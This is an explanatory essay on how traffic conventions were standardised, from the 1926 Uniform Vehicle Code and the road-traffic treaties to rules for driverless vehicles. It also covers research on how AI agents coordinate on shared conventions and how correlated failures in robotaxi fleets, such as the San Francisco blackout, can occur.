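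In *Determining Yellow Change and Clearance Intervals for Left-Turning Phases*, Jerome, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared the new equation with the recorded movements of vehicles that transmit their position and speed. They found that it made yellow too long for left turns and allowed too little time for clearing the junction, partly because drivers speed up again as they leave. They proposed another equation based on how drivers actually turned. States and cities can choose among these methods because no federal standard sets exactly how long a yellow light must last.

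## Uniform codes and treaties: from the 1926 US code to the Vienna Convention

In the early 1920s American states and cities wrote their traffic rules separately, which caused trouble for anyone who drove between them. At the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924), held in Washington that December, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover said he could be convicted on a dozen counts while driving from Washington to New York if he carefully followed either city's rules. Communities can keep different conventions without much harm when their people seldom meet, but cars had put those people on the same roads.

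### Hoover's conferences

More than 900 people attended the two-day meeting, according to Transportation History's *1924* (2021). They came from police departments, motoring organisations, the car industry, educational groups and civic associations. The Commerce Department organised and paid for the meeting with help from nine national associations, which represented motorists, carmakers, taxi owners, railways, streetcar companies, insurers, business in general and the safety movement. Pedestrians had no association of their own among the nine, although Hoover estimated that they made up at least 65 per cent of people using streets and roads at any moment.

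Hoover had set up eight committees six months earlier so that delegates could discuss remedies instead of collecting facts. The committees found that traffic laws varied from place to place and that many communities did not learn from others' experience. A town might keep having crashes at the kind of junction that a neighbouring town had already learned to make safer.

After the conference, a new committee drafted a model law. Its members included police chiefs, insurers, streetcar managers, a lorry manufacturer's representative and a psychologist. J. Allen Davis, a lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California, was the draftsman, and *Uniformity Wanted*, a 1930 report in The Post, describes the law as closely following California's pattern. George Graham, the carmakers' spokesman who had blamed pedestrians before his industry's crash reports came in, chaired the committee that steered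 the whole programme.

The second National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, in March 1926, drew nearly 1,000 delegates by Hoover's count, including official delegates from the governors of 43 of the 48 states. The delegates amended the draft and endorsed it as the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model set of laws for each state to enact.

### What the code contained

The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926) describes the draft's three acts in detail.

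| Act | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Registration and title | Number plates, proof of ownership, a state motor vehicle department, published crash statistics |
| Drivers' licences | A minimum age of 16, an examination for new drivers, suspension of dangerous drivers' licences |
| Operation of vehicles | Keeping right, overtaking, giving way, hand signals, speed, drink-driving, brakes and lights |

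Only part of the third act dealt with conventions, such as who gives way, which states gain by agreeing on. A driving test makes a state's roads safer whatever its neighbours do. The speed limits were 15 mph in congested districts, 20 in residential ones and 35 in open country. Drivers who went faster were presumed to be breaking the law but could try to show that their speed was reasonable.

The first two acts also made travel easier by requiring each state to recognise the others' number plates and licences. To address the shortage of crash records, the code required drivers to report serious crashes within 24 hours and garages to report damaged cars. It also banned red or green lights visible from the front of a vehicle, presumably so nobody would mistake a car for a signal.

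### Why Hoover left it to the states

President Calvin Coolidge told the 1924 conference that Congress could not regulate local traffic. He wanted uniform rules, as far as local needs allowed, but didn't want "the inflexible fiat of central power" to impose them. Hoover took the same position in 1926. He accepted that traffic was an interstate problem, but thought the states had to solve it together, without a federal body to do it for them. He saw the federal government's job as collecting the best ideas and spreading them.

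The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Uniform Traffic Laws*, a pamphlet from about 1932, repeats that control of the roads belonged mainly to the states. It rejects the idea of a federal traffic law, which some people wanted because they thought nothing else would make the rules identical everywhere.

The voluntary approach had a reasonable chance of working for conventions. Once several states had adopted the code, a legislature that was already revising its traffic law had a good reason to copy the text its neighbours used. But each state was also free to improve on the code, and each improvement introduced a new difference between state laws.

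A. B. Barber, the conference's director, complained about this on a visit to Grand Rapids, Michigan. In *Shall We Go All the Way?*, Barber (1928) told his audience that their city had adopted much of the conference's model ordinance for cities but had changed several rules. He didn't claim that the model was always better, but he asked "what would become of uniformity?" if Grand Rapids departed from it on four or five points and Toledo and Milwaukee on four or five others.

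One of the city's changes let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping. The model ordinance banned this unless a special signal allowed it, and Barber said that pedestrians were in greater danger in cities that permitted it. Half a century later, nearly the whole country had adopted the rule he opposed in order to save fuel. Pedestrian accidents then increased, which supported his view.

### How fast the states adopted it

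Virginia acted first, in 1926. By October 1928, some 15 states had adopted the code's rules of the road or revised their own laws to match. Robert Lamont, President Hoover's commerce secretary, put the number at 23 in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Ways and Means to Traffic Safety* (1930). It had reached 34 by about 1932, and the conference's *Summary of Proceedings* (1934) gives the same number, along with several hundred cities and towns.

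These totals overstate how widely the code was adopted, since they include states that adopted only one act and states that only revised existing laws. Pennsylvania had adopted nearly the whole code by 1928, but New Hampshire, California and Oregon had only revised their existing laws.

Utah shows why adopting the code could take years. According to the Utah Highway Patrol's *Uniform Act Regulating Traffic on Highway*, the legislature found the entire code too long and complicated to consider seriously in 1927. By 1931, faster traffic and more accidents had created enough public support to pass the traffic act. Passing the other parts took several more sessions.

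The code also kept changing. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniform Traffic Regulation* (1930) proposed allowing higher speeds in good conditions, because cars and roads had improved, and adding rules for roads with several lanes. Revisions like these let the code benefit from experience, but a state that had copied the 1926 text then had laws that differed from the code again until its legislature acted.

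### Where yellow still means different things

A century later, American states still have different rules for yellow lights. In California, yellow is a warning that green is ending, and a driver may enter the junction until the light turns red. In New Jersey, a driver must stop for yellow unless the car is too close to stop safely.

The difference matters only to a driver who could either stop or get through. The car from the earlier example travels at 30 mph and needs 43 metres to stop. If yellow lasts 4 seconds, the car can cover almost 54 metres before red. A driver 48 metres away when the light changes may therefore carry on in California but has to stop in New Jersey. A visitor from California might expect the car ahead to go through, and hit it from behind when it stops.

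### Did the code save lives?

Hoover told the 1926 conference that the accident hazard was 25 to 30 per cent lower in states with modern motor vehicle laws than in others, but he warned that the effect of such laws was hard to isolate. No state had yet adopted the code, so his figure could only reflect similar laws.

Two years later, using more data, Barber compared the growth in deaths between 1920 and 1926 with the growth in registered vehicles in three regions. The last column of this table combines his two sets of figures.

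| Region | Deaths | Registered vehicles | Deaths per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic states | +64% | +158% | −36% |
| Middle West | +100% | +126% | −12% |
| South | +230% | +194% | +12% |

The North Atlantic states had the most developed motor vehicle laws and the South the least, so Barber credited the laws for the North Atlantic's having the best record. But the regions also differed in their roads, how long people had been driving and how many people lived in cities. Barber also said that the North Atlantic states' laws still lacked uniformity in important respects, so the region had achieved its record without uniform laws.

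A study by the National Safety Council was better designed. It estimated the deaths to expect in seven states that examined new drivers, using their earlier records and the trend in states without licensing. The actual death rates were 4 to 31 per cent lower than expected. This is fairly good evidence that driving tests reduce deaths, though states that introduced them may have taken other safety measures at the same time. The study did not test whether states gain from having the same rules.

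National figures from after 1926 don't show that the code worked either. Deaths per 100,000 registered cars fell from 136 in 1920 to 107 in 1926, then rose to 117 in 1929 while states were adopting the code. The rise doesn't show that the code failed, because the conference's statisticians could not tell whether people were driving each car further, driving faster or driving more recklessly.

The conference never published a comparison of crash rates for locals and out-of-state visitors, which would have tested its main claim that conflicting rules caused crashes. If the claim was right, visitors should have crashed more often than locals, and the gap should have narrowed once both states adopted the code. Better licensing or brakes would not explain a narrower gap, because they would have helped both groups.

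### The treaties

European governments had met the same problem earlier, because their motorists reached a border sooner. The convention they signed in Paris in October 1909 mainly dealt with getting cars and drivers across borders. It created an international certificate, an oval plate with letters for the car's home country, and four standard warning signs, for a bump, a bend, a crossroads and a level crossing. It did not try to unify the rules of the road, and visiting drivers had to follow the rules of each country they entered.

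The Geneva Convention of 1949 went further by requiring each country to use one side of the road throughout its territory. Not every country had done so. Until 1938, for example, Austrians drove on the right in the west of the country and on the left in Vienna.

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, signed in November 1968, came into force in May 1977. Countries that join must make their own rules of the road conform in substance to the convention's, and recognise one another's driving licences. A companion convention on signs and signals treats a yellow light much as New Jersey does.

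The Vienna Convention still lets each country choose its side of the road, set its own speed limits and decide how to punish offenders. Its companion convention allows two designs of stop sign. This sensibly limits how much countries have to harmonise. Britain and Japan can keep left with little trouble for anyone else, because few cars arrive there from countries that keep right.

More than 80 countries are now parties to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Britain signed it in 1968 but didn't ratify it until 2018, when the government wanted other European countries to keep recognising British licences after Brexit.

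The United States belongs to the 1949 convention but not to the Vienna Convention. It has little to gain from joining, since the older treaty already helps Americans drive abroad. Joining would also require the federal government to promise that 50 state legislatures would follow an international text, a promise it had avoided making even about an American text.

### A rule that stopped working

In the opening of *Uniform Traffic Rules for United States Highways Is Great Need*, Hoover appears to say that a township of only three people did not need traffic rules to keep them out of each other's way. Traffic can also outgrow a rule that people already follow.

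Priority from the right means that a driver at an unmarked junction gives way to any vehicle coming from the right. France made this its general rule, the 1926 American code used it for cars that arrived at about the same time, and the Vienna Convention makes it the default in countries that drive on the right. It needs no signs, and it always settles who goes first when two cars approach on crossing roads. It fails if four cars arrive together from four directions, because each has another car on its right.

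The general rule caused a worse problem at roundabouts. Where people drive on the right, traffic circulates anticlockwise, so a car entering the roundabout comes from the right of those already on it. The cars on the roundabout therefore had to stop and let it in. This hardly mattered in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the stopped cars blocked others that were trying to leave.

Suppose a roundabout has room for 20 cars, and 40 cars a minute enter it. If stopping and starting lets only 30 a minute leave, it gains 10 cars a minute and is full within two minutes. No car can then enter until another leaves, and the cars that want to leave are stuck behind those that gave way.

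The remedy was to make entering cars wait for a gap. Britain adopted this rule in 1966, and France introduced it for signposted roundabouts in 1984. Traffic on British roundabouts circulates clockwise, so cars already on the roundabout approach from the right of those entering, and giving way to the right keeps traffic moving. In France traffic circulates the other way, so giving way to the right makes cars on the roundabout stop for those entering, which jams it.

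A French driver who switched to the new rule early and expected entering cars to wait at a roundabout would have hit the first one that followed the old rule. Engineers could see the fault from the queues, without needing a crash, but drivers couldn't fix it without a law and a new sign. Entering traffic still has priority on the Place de l'Étoile in Paris, around the Arc de Triomphe.

### Sweden changes sides

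Sweden drove on the left, while Norway, Denmark and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars nevertheless had the steering wheel on the left, so the driver sat beside the verge and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. About 83 per cent of voters opposed switching to the right in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved the change in 1963.

The government spent four years preparing to move the whole country past the tipping point at once. Officials sent leaflets to households, broadcasters promoted a song about keeping right, and workers replaced or moved some 360,000 road signs. Bus companies needed vehicles with doors on the other side, and several cities scrapped their trams.

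In the early hours of Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities kept nearly all private traffic off the roads. At 4.50 a.m. the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed carefully to the right and waited until 5 a.m. to drive on. The change cost a little over 600 million kronor, or about $120 million at the time.

Crashes did not surge. Police received 125 crash reports on the first Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Annual road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, although Swedes had kept left for the first eight months of that year. But crash rates were back to normal by 1969.

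Temporary speed limits explain some of the fall. Drivers were probably also more careful because they could not yet rely on one another to keep to the correct side. As their trust in the new convention grew, they went back to driving as before. The fall is therefore not evidence that keeping right is safer than keeping left, but the figures do show that a whole country can, with enough preparation, change a convention overnight without a disaster.

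### Cars without drivers

The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Nobody disputed this in 1968, but it became an obstacle once companies wanted to sell self-driving cars.

Governments have relaxed the requirement in two steps. An amendment in force since March 2016 allows systems that take over some of the driving, as long as they meet UN vehicle regulations or the driver can override or switch them off. Since July 2022, a second amendment has treated an automated system as satisfying the requirement for a driver if it complies with a country's technical rules and its law on how such vehicles may operate, but only within that country. A driverless car that is legal in one country may therefore be illegal in the next, a problem the 1909 convention set out to solve for ordinary cars.

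On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two sets because countries approve vehicles in different ways. The first, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that test and approve a vehicle before sale and accept one another's approvals. It covers cars, buses and lorries, among other vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The second is a global technical regulation, which countries with other systems, including the United States, can write into their own law. China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

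The global regulation took about ten years to draft. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The regulation doesn't set a single score that a vehicle must reach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles and report problems after release. Regulators have therefore required some accident feedback from the start, which the American states of the 1920s mostly failed to do.

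Regulators still had much to do after June. Many older vehicle regulations assume that a person is driving, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that expert groups had by then proposed 92 amendments to 88 of them. The groups had hoped to finish all the amendments for the June session, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) records a warning of delays and a proposal to leave some until November 2026.

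One unfinished item was a marker lamp to tell other road users that a car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz has chosen turquoise for its lamps. Any colour that other lights don't already use would work, as long as carmakers agree on it and pedestrians learn what it means.

The June rules govern how manufacturers build and test vehicles, but local traffic law determines which of two driverless cars from different companies should go first at a junction, and what a yellow light means. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework that will need refinement.

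### Crashes, borders or industry

Hoover called his conferences to reduce crashes, and in Utah crashes helped the code pass the legislature. In 1930 the conference noted that many crashes occurred because drivers ignored the right of way or drove on the wrong side of the road, so it urged states to adopt the code's rules on both.

But crash evidence is a poor explanation for which parts of the code spread. The best evidence was for driving tests, yet in about 1932 fewer than half the states required them. The rules of the road spread fastest, although there was hardly any direct evidence that making them uniform saved lives. This is partly because changing a give-way rule costs a state far less than examining every new driver.

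Travel between states explains the pattern better. Governor Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania supported uniform rules because of the "tremendous increase in interstate traffic". The Post's 1930 report describes long-distance buses and goods lorries subject to conflicting laws, and tourists who went north in summer and south in winter. Cross-border travel also motivated the 1909 convention, when motoring deaths were still few, and Britain's ratification of the Vienna Convention in 2018. It was a large part of Sweden's reason for switching to driving on the right, too.

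Industry had its greatest influence on who wrote the rules and what the rules left out. The National Chamber of Commerce, which lent its headquarters to the 1924 conference and helped pay for the series, urged state legislatures to make their traffic laws uniform. In 1926 it also opposed compulsory car insurance, saying it had found no reason to believe insurance would reduce accidents. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Ralph Nader later accused the car and insurance industries of financing safety organisations, including the National Safety Council, as a cheap alternative to building safer vehicles.

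The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles had similar origins. Governments agreed on them while such vehicles were still uncommon, and *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that manufacturers had worried about having to meet different rules in each country.

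## What happens when AI agents follow different conventions

Under the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, local traffic law determines which of two cars from different companies should go first at a junction. Most other AI agents have no such law, and their developers may have taught them different rules for the same situation.

### An ambulance and two rules for yielding

When an ambulance comes up behind them, American drivers should pull over to the right and Indian drivers to the left. Hammond and colleagues gave each rule to a different AI model and put both models on the same road. Both were versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on questions and answers about driving. A stronger model wrote the training examples, and people checked them.

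In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in writing, and each driving model replied with one action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. The researchers counted a failure when the two actions conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The US and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Two GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

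Forty simulations is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be luck. How to interpret it is less certain. The researchers built the conflict into the test by choosing rules that clashed. They also compared the specialised pair with ordinary models rather than with two US-trained models, so some of the failures could have come from the extra training. Hammond and colleagues add that real vehicles, with complex sensors and continuous steering, might behave differently.

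The models also had no chance to agree on a rule. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents communicate and reason better, except where time is short or messages take a lot of resources to send.

### Agreement by trial and error

Agents that meet often enough may settle on a convention without discussing it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with the naming game, a standard model of how a group settles on a word. They took 24 copies of one language model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings but wasn't told it belonged to a group.

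Most early meetings ended without a match, since two agents choosing at random from ten letters pick the same one only one time in ten. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. In a version with two letters, agents that matched in their first meeting kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and agents that didn't match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Drivers choosing a side of the road would converge in a similar way.

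This is good evidence that agents can settle on a convention without a rule-maker. But they did it by failing repeatedly, losing 50 points each time. Repeated failure would be tolerable at a loading bay, where it means wasted trips, but not on a narrow road, where it could mean crashes.

The agreed convention could also be fragile. Once a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The share of added agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In a group of 48, 2 per cent is a single agent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter even without the added agents. Similar experiments with people put the threshold at about 25 per cent.

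In the drivers' game, the tipping point was one half because neither side of the road was better. The AI groups favoured some letters and sometimes tried them even when everyone else was using another. Someone who wanted to change an unwritten convention among agents might therefore need to add only a few agents of their own. Testing a single agent would not always have revealed these preferences, because in some cases agents showed none until they had met others.

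Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents from different developers would agree.

### Strangers who can't talk

Agents from different developers may meet only once, with no shared history. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with nine small games. In one, a player called Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from her partner Bob, who has to guess which it is. Alice can signal to him by switching on a lamp or leaving it off, which uses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't.

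The lamp works only if both players give it the same meaning. If they do so with probability *q*, and Bob always acts on the signal, the average payoff is:

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the lamp is better only if *q* is above three quarters. For strangers with no convention, *q* is about one half, and choosing the lamp earns about zero points on average.

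Many models used the lamp anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose "on" to mean cat, after noting no real reason to prefer either meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose "on" to mean dog, because a light is a kind of warning. Other agents relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog in English but *Hund* before *Katze* in German. All of them were looking for a focal point, but different models settled on different solutions.

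Another game is based on a real incident from 2024, when two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers, who then go ahead, but two equally cautious cars can block each other. Both cars came from one company and followed the same convention, so they needed a rule that gave one of them priority, such as a sign favoring one direction.

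GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine games, even when each played with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short statement of principles that all developers could share, which told the agents to avoid actions that depended on an arbitrary convention. With the principles, Grok failed less often in six games and GPT-5.2 in five. In the lamp game, agents now removed the wall. But the principles made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

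Newer models did much better in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers. Each model had two hours to write and test a program that would play a cooperative game with an unfamiliar partner. The model could test the program only against itself.

One game simulated a kitchen shared by two cooks. In one layout, programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 points when paired with themselves and 191 when paired with programs that other copies of GPT-6 Astra had written separately. Programs trained by playing with themselves, a common method, fell from 172 to 36 in the same comparison. Pairs of programs written by different models also beat the best earlier method in every version of the kitchen game and of a card game called Yokai. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair, and weaker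 models did worse.

The two studies differ in more than the age of the models. A kitchen game lasts many moves, so a program can adapt to its partner, while Alice gets one signal. Chirra and colleagues also let the models test and revise their programs, while the models in the earlier study had a single attempt. Both studies told the models to prepare for strangers. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for programs that played well with copies of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs that lost more when paired with a stranger. A developer that trains its agents only to work with one another could therefore make them worse at working with other developers' agents.

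### Writing the convention down

Chirra and colleagues also tested the value of written conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Some players have written down conventions for what the hints mean, and the researchers paired the models' programs with a bot that follows one set of these conventions.

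| Model | Average score without the written conventions | Average score with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

The bot scores 21.05 when playing with a copy of itself. Every model did better with the written conventions than the best model had done without them, so sharing a text mattered more here than using a more capable model. This supports the argument for early rules, but only where partners follow the same text. The written conventions made little difference when the models played with other bots that had learned from records of human games, with two models scoring slightly higher and two slightly lower.

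### Agents that can talk

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents the same maze, with about half the squares hidden from each agent. The agents could talk freely but had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map.

In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The mismatch wasn't obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. The haulier's and warehouse's agents had the same problem with silence, since each used a workable convention without telling the other.

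Pairs of different models disagreed more often than pairs of the same model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. But xAI's Grok 3 mini did nearly as well with other developers' models as with a copy of itself, and it challenged wrong moves instead of giving in.

The first message strongly affected the results. OpenAI's o3 model began by describing how it numbered the squares, where the start was and what information it needed. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Results improved substantially even if a weaker model took over after o3's first message. Bringing o3 in later helped less, probably because it tended to copy how the weaker models were already communicating.

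Agents can also talk to each other without settling what they need to agree on. In Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), two copies of a model each added a different feature to the same software and could message each other at any time. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Messages reduced clashes between their edits but didn't significantly increase success. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use.

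The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 per cent, an agent had clearly explained its work but its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and only 26 per cent came from poor communication. These agents are now old, and since both agents in a pair came from the same model, differences between developers' conventions can't explain their failures.

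Mixing models may not lower overall performance much. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did when teamed with copies of themselves. But the mixed teams usually did better on the rest of the work, and five of the six had overall scores within 0.8 points of the comparison score.

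### Which road problems talking could solve

Two agents could settle the ambulance problem with one message, and the narrow passage with a message and a way to break ties. They want the same result, they know what they have to decide, and neither loses much by following the other. Agents could settle many other matters the same way, such as which date format to use or what silence means, if the first message raises the question.

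Yellow lights are a harder case, because a driver from California and one from New Jersey can each be sure what yellow means, yet understand it differently, so neither has a reason to ask. Agents may be no better at noticing such differences. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with fixed roles tended to continue their tasks rather than stop to clarify. They did worst when their instructions were only partly clear. A common rule written in advance would help more here, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the difference.

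Some decisions leave too little time for a conversation. Two cars 80 metres apart, each driving towards the other at 30 mph, would meet in about three seconds. If each message took a second, they could exchange three, while the agents in the maze had up to 50 turns. A short coded signal would be much faster, but developers would have to agree beforehand on what it meant.

Cars that settle priority between themselves also leave out pedestrians, who have to guess what the cars have agreed. The cars still need to follow a convention that pedestrians already know.

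Communication between agents helps least when one of them gains by breaking the rule, as a speeding driver does. An agent in a hurry can promise to give way and then go first. In *CooperBench*, agents broke promises though they had nothing to gain.

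## When many agents make the same mistake at once

Agents that run the same software are less likely to disagree about a convention, but they also make the same mistakes. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was towing a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had a passenger, and the damage was minor. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

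A human driver could have misjudged the pickup too. But if one driver in 1,000 would have hit it, and drivers make such errors independently, the next driver would still have had only a one in 1,000 chance of hitting it. The second Waymo car ran the same software as the first, so it was likely to make the same error.

### How correlation changes the worst days

Suppose a city has 4,000 robotaxis, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The city will average four failures a day whether the cars fail independently or all together, but the worst days are much worse if they fail together, because all 4,000 fail at once.

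Let *N* be the number of cars and *p* the probability that each one fails. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Once one car has failed, the probability that another particular car fails on the same day is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). To find how much the daily total varies, add *p*(1 − *p*) for each car, then *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ways of picking one car and then another. The sum is the variance:

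variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Its square root, the standard deviation, is the usual measure of how far the daily total strays from its average.

| Correlation *r* | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Chance that another particular car fails once one has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 13 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 126 | 100% |

When *r* is 1, nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 4,000 cars fail.

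A correlation as small as 0.01 could mean that an average of 3.6 cars fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and that about 400 fail on the remaining day, when something affects the whole fleet. City officials might watch such a fleet for two years and conclude that no more than a handful of cars ever fail in a day. If the failures were independent, more than 15 would occur in one day less than once in 500 years, and a city that could tow 15 cars a day would have little to worry about.

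Road crashes have mostly been like the top row of the table. About 100 people a day died on American roads in 2025, most of them in separate crashes that the police and hospitals could deal with one at a time. Engineers can also learn more from separate crashes, because a hundred crashes with different causes can reveal many faults, while 400 copies of one mistake reveal a single fault and do 400 times the harm.

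The formula gives a rough measure of this loss. Dividing *N* by the expression in square brackets gives the number of independent cars whose record would be as good a guide to the failure rate. For 4,000 cars and a correlation of 0.01, that number is about 98. It can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 here, however many cars the company adds. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) similarly concludes that when financial agents share a model, their common risk does not average out as their number grows.

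With ten cars, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation by only about 4 per cent, but with 4,000 cars it makes it more than six times as large. A developer could therefore test ten agents thoroughly and miss a correlation that would cause most of the variation among thousands.

Human drivers don't fail independently either. Fog or ice can cause many to crash on the same morning, and more of them drive drunk on the same holidays. In 2020 the pandemic changed how people drove across the United States. But fog and ice are usually local, and drivers respond to them differently. Some slow down, some stay at home and others drive as usual. The police and hospitals also know roughly when to expect ice and holiday drinking, while the trigger for a software failure may be something nobody has thought of.

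### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage began at 1.09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later, Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported.

Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

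Those answers usually came quickly. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and workers fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help, although the company says ordinary congestion caused some of them. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). SFCTA also refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

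A small share of the stops caused most of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way, and another car that blocked a crew heading to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. The calls totaled more than two and a half hours, most of it spent on hold. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. It believes the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

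Each request for confirmation was reasonable on its own, but hundreds of cars had the same reason to send one on the same evening, and they all relied on the same group of workers. Suppose those workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, no car waits long. If 30 arrive each minute, after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages with no sign of this problem. Like the French rule for roundabouts, they failed when traffic grew.

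### What Smith made of it

Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection. The remote workers might have sent advice that the cars' software rejected. Or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its workers could handle, which could cause much longer delays than the shortage of workers alone. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the third explanation best, but it doesn't show whether the company managed the queue badly or just had too few workers.

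Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in the order they arrive doesn't help much if the first car in the queue can't move until another car does. Someone has to work out which car to free first, which may be difficult in a system that treats each car as independent.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, distinguishes between an outside event that hits many separate systems, a single point of failure, and a failure that arises as agents interact. The blackout involved all three, since the power cut reached hundreds of cars, the cars depended on one group of workers, and then the cars got in each other's way. Giving each car better software for dark traffic signals would reduce requests to those workers, but it wouldn't untangle cars that had stopped for some other reason.

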